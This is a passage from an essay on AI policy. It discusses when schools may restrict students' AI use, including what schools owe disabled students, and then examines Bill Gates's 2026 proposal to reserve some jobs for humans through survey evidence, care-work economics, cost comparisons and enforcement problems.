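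Yao's argument therefore supports a common core of skills better than it supports the whole curriculum. Children haven't yet chosen what to specialize in, which is a separate reason to teach them more than the core. The philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote of a child's "right to an open future". A 13-year-old who lets a chatbot do all her algebra may close off engineering before she knows whether she would enjoy it.

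Yao also gives no evidence that writing about *Macbeth* makes anyone better at challenging a landlord. Psychologists have known since Edward Thorndike's experiments in 1901 that practice at one task often does little for a different one. Schools that want students to be able to contest decisions should have them practice that directly, for example by finding the unsupported claims in a report that an AI wrote. Yao's proposed assessments would partly do this by having students justify their choice of sources, compare an AI's claim with the original document and respond to an objection they hadn't seen before.

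Someone could also use a second AI to check the first. That would help many people, but they would still have to know what they wanted and understand the explanation. Anyone who tries to read a novel in a foreign language by looking up every word finds that having information available isn't the same as knowing it.

### When a school may forbid a tool

Many restrictions on AI protect other people rather than limiting someone's choices for their own good, which would be paternalism. A nursing school that makes students calculate doses unaided is protecting patients. Exams without AI protect employers who rely on the grades and students who did their own work.

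Practice is a harder case, since a student who skips it mainly harms herself. Students tend to misjudge that harm. At Middlebury, those who had studied without AI guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9. Schools can misjudge the harm too, and a complete ban at Middlebury would have kept students from learning more. A school should therefore forbid AI only when it would do what the exercise is meant to teach, and should tell students what that is. Yao similarly thinks some tasks should remain free of AI because they train fluency or memory, and distinguishes useful difficulty from difficulty that only keeps people out.

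The school also has to be able to enforce the rule. A ban on AI for homework mostly penalizes students who obey it. Software that detects AI writing doesn't solve this, because it can't measure whether the student learned anything. Some Middlebury students had ChatGPT both explain the subject and write for them. A detector flagged 57% of the text in their essays, yet they had the highest average score on the test that followed. Schools would do better to move the most important practice into class, where a teacher can see who is stuck.

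Age matters because younger children are worse at judging what they have understood. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a 2026 paper on primary school math, warns that primary pupils are still developing awareness of their own thinking, so they may be especially likely to accept a chatbot's answer uncritically. Almost all later learning also builds on early skills. In the Chinese county, students in grades 7 to 9 lost more than older ones. High achievers also lost more than others, so good grades are not a reason to exempt a student from the rules.

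Teachers should decide when young children use AI. Teenagers can have more choice as they get older, provided that regular tests without AI show them the consequences of their choices. Universities have little reason to restrict how a 20-year-old studies. She is free to waste her tuition by having a chatbot do the exercises, just as she is free to skip lectures, and the university may refuse her a degree if she fails the exam.

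### What schools owe disabled students

A rule that bans AI for everyone can exclude students who need it. Yao warns that requiring students to do every step unaided can punish those with disabilities, and suggests asking which ability a task is meant to teach or test. A dyslexic student who dictates a history essay and has software correct the spelling has still chosen the evidence and made the argument. On a spelling test, the same software would do the whole exercise. British law similarly requires universities to make reasonable adjustments to how they test disabled students, but not to lower the standard of competence.

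It is harder to decide how much AI should help when a disability affects the skill a course teaches. Suppose a brain injury makes it hard for a student to organize paragraphs. In a history course, AI could arrange her points, and she could defend them in conversation. In a composition course, arranging them is much of what she is there to learn, so the school should first offer her more time and teaching.

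Replacing essays with handwritten or oral exams can create barriers for students who can't write quickly by hand or who stammer. Schools can offer a laptop without a chatbot, or let a student answer questions in writing. They should also try to keep these arrangements private, because if only one student in the room is allowed to use a tool, everyone else learns that she has a disability.

Schools also owe disabled students instruction. A school could give a struggling reader a program that summarizes every book and then stop paying a specialist to teach her to read. She might get better grades but still be unable to check what the program left out.

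## Reserving some jobs for people: Bill Gates's 2026 proposal

On 26 August 2026, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed reserving some paid jobs for people, even if machines could do the work. He calls these jobs "Human Reserved". The proposal is meant partly for the workers and partly for the people they serve, whereas a school that keeps chatbots out of an exercise does so mainly for the student.

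### What Gates proposed

The proposal takes up a few paragraphs of a 6,000-word essay on preparing for AI. In *L'era turbolenta dell'AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*, an Italian translation of the essay, Gates describes the paid carers who looked after his father before he died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. They worked day and night, and they knew when he was hungry even if he couldn't tell them. Gates writes that no robot could or should have done this.

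A law reserving a job for people is needed only if a robot could do that job. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged English version, Gates imagines a robot telling a patient that a disease is incurable. "There's no technical reason why it couldn't," he writes. "Yet it shouldn't."

The name reminds Gates of nature reserves, places "where we could put buildings and roads, but we choose not to", as quoted in HCAMag's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work*. In both cases, a society can give up something profitable to keep something it values more. But unlike a forest, which a government can leave alone, a reserved job needs somebody to do it every day and somebody else to pay for it.

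Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reports that Gates wants to permanently reserve some work to which people are clearly better suited, and he suggested childcare and jury service as examples. He also wants temporary protection for people such as factory workers late in their careers who can't realistically start again in another field. In education and health care, he would let workers use AI but protect the profession.

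He also wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for when people use their models. An American employer who hires someone pays payroll tax on the wages, but one who buys a robot can usually deduct the price immediately. A tax would reduce this incentive to replace people and help pay for retraining.

Gates told Axios that in "a very extreme form" of the idea, society might initially reserve 40% of jobs for people, and that he couldn't get any higher. GeekWire describes the figure as a share of work rather than jobs, and reports that Gates discussed ways to reach it with the chatbot Claude, using shorter workdays and earlier retirement to share the remaining work among more people. Reserving 40% of work could therefore preserve more than 40% of jobs. If people kept 40% of today's working hours and the normal week fell from 40 hours to 25, there would be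 jobs for 64% of today's workers.

### Two grounds that protect different jobs

Gates gives two reasons for reserving some jobs for people. Some services are worse when no person provides them, and some workers would suffer too much if they lost their jobs. Sunny K S notes in *‘Humans Only’* that these are separate tests and could lead to very different policies. The table applies both tests to four kinds of worker.

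| Worker | Is the service worse without a person? | Would losing the job cause great hardship? | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priest | Yes, for most believers | For relatively few people | Permanent |
| Builder aged 55 | No | Yes | Until retirement |
| Childcare worker | Yes | Yes | Permanent |
| Search marketing strategist | No | Usually less | None |

Hardship is a reason to protect the workers who would lose their jobs, not to reserve their occupation for people forever. A 55-year-old builder may have a claim to finish his career, but that doesn't give a 20-year-old a claim to start one in the same trade. In 1974, the printers' union in New York let two newspapers automate typesetting in return for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 printers. The trade disappeared as those printers retired.

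If a service is worse without a person, the reason to keep one doesn't depend on the worker's age or job prospects. A hospital that wanted a person to tell patients they have an incurable disease would need one even if every doctor could easily find other work. It also wouldn't have to reserve a whole job, because breaking bad news is a small part of what a doctor does.

In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) agrees with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first, but argues that two of Gates's three main proposals would fail. Temporary protection could hurt young workers further, because employers who must keep older workers may save money by hiring even fewer beginners.

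### What people want to reserve

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults in 2025 about 940 occupations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that participants rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it existed and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and at lower cost. The share of occupations with support for automation rose from 30% to 58%.

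Respondents still opposed automating about 12% of occupations because they considered it morally repugnant, meaning wrong in itself whatever the benefits. A post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog, *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), lists some of the repugnance scores on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86. File clerks scored 2.17.

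Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to automation is about performance, but their totals are less clear. At first, respondents didn't support automation in 70% of occupations. The prospect of better and cheaper AI won support in two-fifths of these. That left 42% of all occupations without support, far more than the 12% that respondents found it repugnant to automate. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) mentions nuclear reactor operators and bakers among the occupations where better technology alone didn't win support. Some respondents may not have believed that an AI could run a reactor more safely, and others may simply like the idea of a human baker.

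The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation. That is enough to distinguish clergy from file clerks, but not to show that people object more to automating the work of clergy than that of nannies. Occupations also vary enormously in size, so 12% of occupations could be a larger or smaller share of jobs. Respondents were judging other people's work, with nothing at stake themselves, and Riley acknowledges that people may feel less comfortable once automation happens.

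Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford instead asked workers about 844 tasks in their own occupations, 104 in all. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. Workers know which parts of their jobs are tedious and which need judgment, but they also want to protect their wages. Their answers are therefore good evidence of which tasks they would like to stop doing, but weaker evidence of which tasks their customers need a person to do.

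Wheeler and colleagues' own survey, published in November 2026, asked about everyday life as well as work. Each of 289 American adults considered nine of 45 tasks and chose how much of each an AI should do, from none (0) to all of it (4). Answers averaged 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. For mental health tasks, 32% of answers were "none" and 10% were "the entire amount".

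The same people rated all nine areas of life, so differences between the areas can't be due to who answered. But all the participants had used AI and 62% viewed it positively, so the survey probably overstates the public's willingness to hand tasks over to AI. It also can't show what caused people's preferences. Other factors being equal, people who trusted the AI completely wanted it to do almost two points more of a task than people who didn't trust it at all. People who were extremely worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted it to do only about 0.3 points less than those who weren't worried.

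Wheeler and colleagues also emphasize that people want to keep control, but only 8.8% of usable written answers explicitly asked for human approval or oversight. More importantly, someone who doesn't want an AI's help with her own grief may not want to stop her neighbor from using it. To measure support for banning machines from a job, researchers would have to ask about a ban directly, and they should tell respondents how much more the human service would cost.

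### Preferring a person and being owed one

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He answers in part that people may prefer a human to do some things, such as tailor a suit by hand or compete in a chess championship. He distinguishes these preferences from "moral limits" to automation, which arise when people believe that a human ought to do something, however good the machine's results are.

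A preference for human workers rarely justifies reserving a job by law. If customers will pay for a human baker, the bakery has reason to employ one. The market works less well when the person who receives the service doesn't choose it, as in a nursing home where the owner decides whether a person or a machine helps residents at night, or when only rich people can afford a human. Even then, a subsidy or a right to ask for a person might be enough.

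Moral limits give a stronger reason for a law, but Susskind doubts that all of them will last. He argues that if the quality of the result matters at all, machines may eventually become so much better than people that their advantage outweighs the reasons for using a person. Only a belief that doesn't depend on results would hold however much machines improved.

Gates's example of the incurable disease probably does depend on consequences. Suppose a patient is lying awake waiting for her scan results, and her doctor will be away for a week. If she asks the hospital's program for them, most people would think it crueler to keep her waiting than to let the program answer. A right to hear the news from a person would protect patients who want that without forcing her to wait.

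### Is moral repugnance evidence?

A strong feeling that something is wrong can be a reason to suspect that it is. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997) that revulsion at human cloning was "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that people may not be able to put fully into words. He admitted that revulsion isn't an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them.

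There are many such cases. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Many Americans in the early 19th century thought life insurance was an indecent way to profit from a death. Kass himself opposed in vitro fertilization in the early 1970s, and more than 10 million children have since been born through it.

This list is selective, though. Repugnance at slavery and child labor grew over time, and people now call that moral progress. Repugnance can also fade because people get used to something harmful. So when people stop finding a practice repugnant, that doesn't show they were wrong to begin with.

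The views of the people most affected are better evidence. Couples in interracial marriages didn't share the onlookers' disgust, and the harms that opponents predicted didn't appear. Enslaved people, by contrast, objected to slavery from the start. Most of the people who rated therapists and clergy for Friis and Riley were presumably onlookers, so asking patients and churchgoers separately would be useful.

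One can also check whether people apply their reason consistently. Someone who objects to a machine at a deathbed because it can't really pay attention to the dying person should also object to a nurse who reads comforting words from a card while checking her phone. Someone who accepts the nurse but rejects the machine either has another reason or is biased in favor of people.

Experiments with labels don't settle this. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard if they learned a reply came from an AI. The label is relevant if part of the comfort comes from knowing that somebody took the trouble to write, so this reaction isn't necessarily bias, even though the label doesn't change the words.

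Familiarity also affects which uses of AI people accept. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 American adults about 100 ways of using or treating AI. They could predict how acceptable the public found each one from how many people considered it risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. Unnaturalness is the weakest moral reason of these, because eyeglasses and vaccines are unnatural too.

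People with more experience of AI also found more of its uses acceptable. They may have overcome a prejudice, or they may have used AI more because they liked it in the first place. Researchers could test this by lending care robots to a random half of a group of volunteers for a year. If the users' unease faded and they were no lonelier or worse cared for than the other volunteers, the unease probably came from unfamiliarity. If they became lonelier, the unease was a useful warning, even if it faded.

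Some jobs score high on the repugnance scale even though giving them to AI would wrong nobody. Athletes scored 5.52, only slightly below marriage therapists, but most people would just find a robot basketball league pointless. Governments would not need to ban it, because nobody would want to watch. Repugnance is therefore a good reason to investigate a use of AI, and perhaps to delay it, but not enough to ban it permanently.

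### Care work

While much of the early debate about care robots concerned their effects on patients, the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor examined their effects on carers in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011). She argued that caring for someone develops the carer's character. Carers learn to respond to suffering instead of turning away from it, and they come to understand that they have depended on others and will do so again. Like the internal goods of mathematics, these benefits are available only to people who take part.

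Vallor still thought robots could have a role in care, because a carer who is exhausted and has no help may become resentful instead of compassionate. A machine that lifts a heavy patient or watches over him at night could help a daughter go on caring for her father, though on this view it would be harmful if it replaced her.

Her argument is a good reason for people to take part in care, but a poor reason to make a patient accept it. If an old man would rather have a machine wash him, his wish should count for more than what his nurse would learn from doing it. The people who already do most of this work are mainly women and often poorly paid, and the argument can sound hollow to them when more men and rich people could share the work and any benefit it brings.

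Some patients may well prefer a machine for intimate tasks. Jana Holthöwer and Jenny van Doorn found in 2022 that people buying embarrassing products felt less judged by a robot than by a human. Being washed or helped on the toilet is far more embarrassing than buying something at a pharmacy, and it happens every day. But in 2012, Cory-Ann Smarr and colleagues found that 21 older Americans generally preferred a robot for housework and a person for help with bathing and dressing. The group was small and had seen the robot only on video. A nursing home could ask each resident which they prefer.

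Infants can't tell anyone what they prefer, and a mistake could harm them for life. In an experiment in Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned children from orphanages to foster families or to ordinary institutional care. At four and a half, the foster group's IQs averaged about 8 points higher. The study didn't involve machines, but it shows how much children can lose without a consistent and responsive carer. Nobody could ethically run the experiment needed to show that a robot is an adequate substitute, so there is a strong case for reserving infant care for people, even without a principled objection to machines.

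If care work is reserved for people, enough people must still be willing to do it. American home care aides earned a median of about $17 an hour in 2024, and childcare workers about $15. A government that considers this work too valuable for machines but leaves the pay unchanged makes carers bear much of the cost through low wages. Higher pay would attract more workers, but families or taxpayers would have to fund it.

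Even at a low wage of $20 an hour, having one carer present day and night costs about $175,000 a year. Few families can pay for the kind of care that Gates's father received, and without a robot, many of them would have no one to help at 3:00 a.m.

Gates accepts that Japan, with its shrinking workforce, might welcome robot carers. The Japanese government estimated in 2024 that the country would need 2.72 million care workers by 2040 and would be about 570,000 short. If Japan reserved all care work for people and couldn't recruit more carers, about a fifth of the work would go undone.

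Robots haven't solved the problem so far. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff in a Japanese nursing home stop using a lifting robot because moving it from room to room took too long. But Karen Eggleston and colleagues found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more carers than those without. This suggests that homes can use machines for lifting and monitoring without giving up human company. A rule guaranteeing each resident some time with a person every day would protect what Gates valued in his father's carers better than a ban on robots would.

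### The cost of reserving one job

Gates's essay mentions a worker who earns $20 an hour and loses the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. Suppose she is a 55-year-old builder who works 2,000 hours a year and plans to retire at 65, and the robot does the same work in the same time. Reserving her job would then cost her employer an extra $20,000 a year, or $200,000 over ten years.

The alternative is to let the robot replace her and compensate her for lost pay. If she were out of work for a year and then found a job at $15 an hour, she would lose $40,000 in the first year and $10,000 in each of the next nine, or $130,000 in total. The table shows how the comparison changes with other assumptions. It leaves out taxes, interest and changes in prices.

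| Without protection | Robot's hourly cost | Pay she would lose | Extra cost of reserving her job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New job at $15 after one year | $10 | $130,000 | $200,000 |
| New job at $15 after one year | $5 | $130,000 | $300,000 |
| New job at $10 after two years | $10 | $240,000 | $200,000 |
| No new job | $10 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

If she can find decent work elsewhere, compensating her costs $70,000 less than reserving her job, and the difference grows if robots get cheaper. If she can't, reserving the job costs half as much as replacing her pay, because her labor has no better use. The economic case for the proposal is therefore strongest if jobs disappear for good, as Gates forecasts. If displaced workers find new jobs as they did in the past, governments would usually do better to help them change jobs.

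The table doesn't count the value of her free time, and many 55-year-olds would gladly take less than full pay to have more of it. It also leaves out what work gives people besides money. In the first row, reserving the job is still worthwhile if keeping it is worth at least $7,000 a year to her beyond the pay, which it might be for someone whose friends are all at work.

Markets may not take this value into account. In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) describes a developer who prices a machine according to what it would cost to use people instead. If the machine makes the work less meaningful, workers may want higher wages to do it, so the developer can charge more. The machine can therefore be profitable even if it makes society worse off. This is a reason for governments to consider the meaning of work when they tax or regulate AI, but it doesn't show that any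 particular job is meaningful.

Gates argues that faster innovation will let society afford "a little inefficiency". If reserving each job cost $20,000 a year, reserving 40% of America's roughly 160 million jobs would cost about $1.3 trillion a year, or around 4% of national output. The cost might be much lower, because machines wouldn't be cheaper in every job, but reserving work on that scale could require more than a little inefficiency.

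### Who decides, and who pays

Gates leaves open who should choose the reserved jobs, but wants a public, democratic process. Simply following public opinion could protect the wrong people. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and employ a larger share of White workers. A legislature that followed their survey would protect therapists but not file clerks, who might have a harder time finding new work.

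Lobbying could make this worse, because every profession can find a reason why its work needs a human. A legislature could limit the effect of lobbying by requiring a stated reason for each proposed protection. Protection meant to spare current workers hardship should specify which workers it covers and end when they retire. Permanent protection should require evidence from the people who use the service, not only from those who sell it.

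If employers have to pay the extra wages, they will try to pass the cost on to customers. That may be acceptable when the customer is a property developer, but it is harder to defend when the customer is a single mother paying for childcare. For services like childcare, a subsidy from general taxes would be fairer.

Another possibility is to let employers automate and share the savings with workers. In 1960, shipping companies on the Pacific coast of the United States agreed to pay $29 million into a fund over five and a half years in return for the freedom to mechanize their docks. The money paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings for dockworkers. This kept dockworkers from bearing all the losses from mechanization, without requiring anyone to unload ships by hand.

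A tax on robots could work in a similar way. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles calculated that the best policy in their economic model is to tax robots while workers who can no longer change occupation are still employed, and to drop the tax once they retire. Such a tax suits temporary protection, but it can't pay for a complete ban, because robots barred from a job bring in no revenue.

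### Evasion and foreign competition

Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Human reserved’* (2026) raises the question of what would stop an employer from using loopholes to automate a reserved job. A company could employ one person to approve the work of fifty machines and call that person the worker. It could also sell the same service under another name, just as ChatGPT stayed available in Illinois after the state banned AI therapy.

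Rules reserving jobs for people are easier to enforce if an inspector can count the people. American states already limit how many small children one adult may look after in a nursery, and California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on an ordinary hospital ward. A government could reserve such work by saying that robots don't count toward the minimum. An inspector would find it much harder to tell whether a person or a program had written a legal brief.

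Even an enforceable rule can preserve a job that no longer has a purpose. American railroads kept firemen on diesel locomotives for decades, though firemen were originally hired to tend the boilers of steam engines. The rule protected their income, but a worker who knows his job is unnecessary may get little of the dignity Gates hopes to preserve, and might be better off with an early pension than a reserved job.

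Foreign competition is most serious for factory workers, whom Gates gave as an example of people needing temporary protection. Suppose wages make up 30% of a product's cost, and a foreign factory uses robots to halve its wage bill. It can then sell the product for 15% less. To offset that difference at home, the government would need a tariff of about 18%, which wouldn't help domestic factories sell abroad. Construction is easier to protect because most of the work has to happen on site.

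Countries also start from different positions. Sunny K S cites an official estimate that India needs nearly 7.85 million additional jobs outside farming every year until 2030. Protecting existing workers wouldn't create those additional jobs, though keeping entry-level work open to people might help. Automation could also make services affordable for Indians who now go without them.

Care jobs can't move abroad in the same way, because care has to be given in person. But a rich country that reserves care jobs for people while its own workforce shrinks will probably recruit more carers from poorer countries, leaving fewer to look after old people there.
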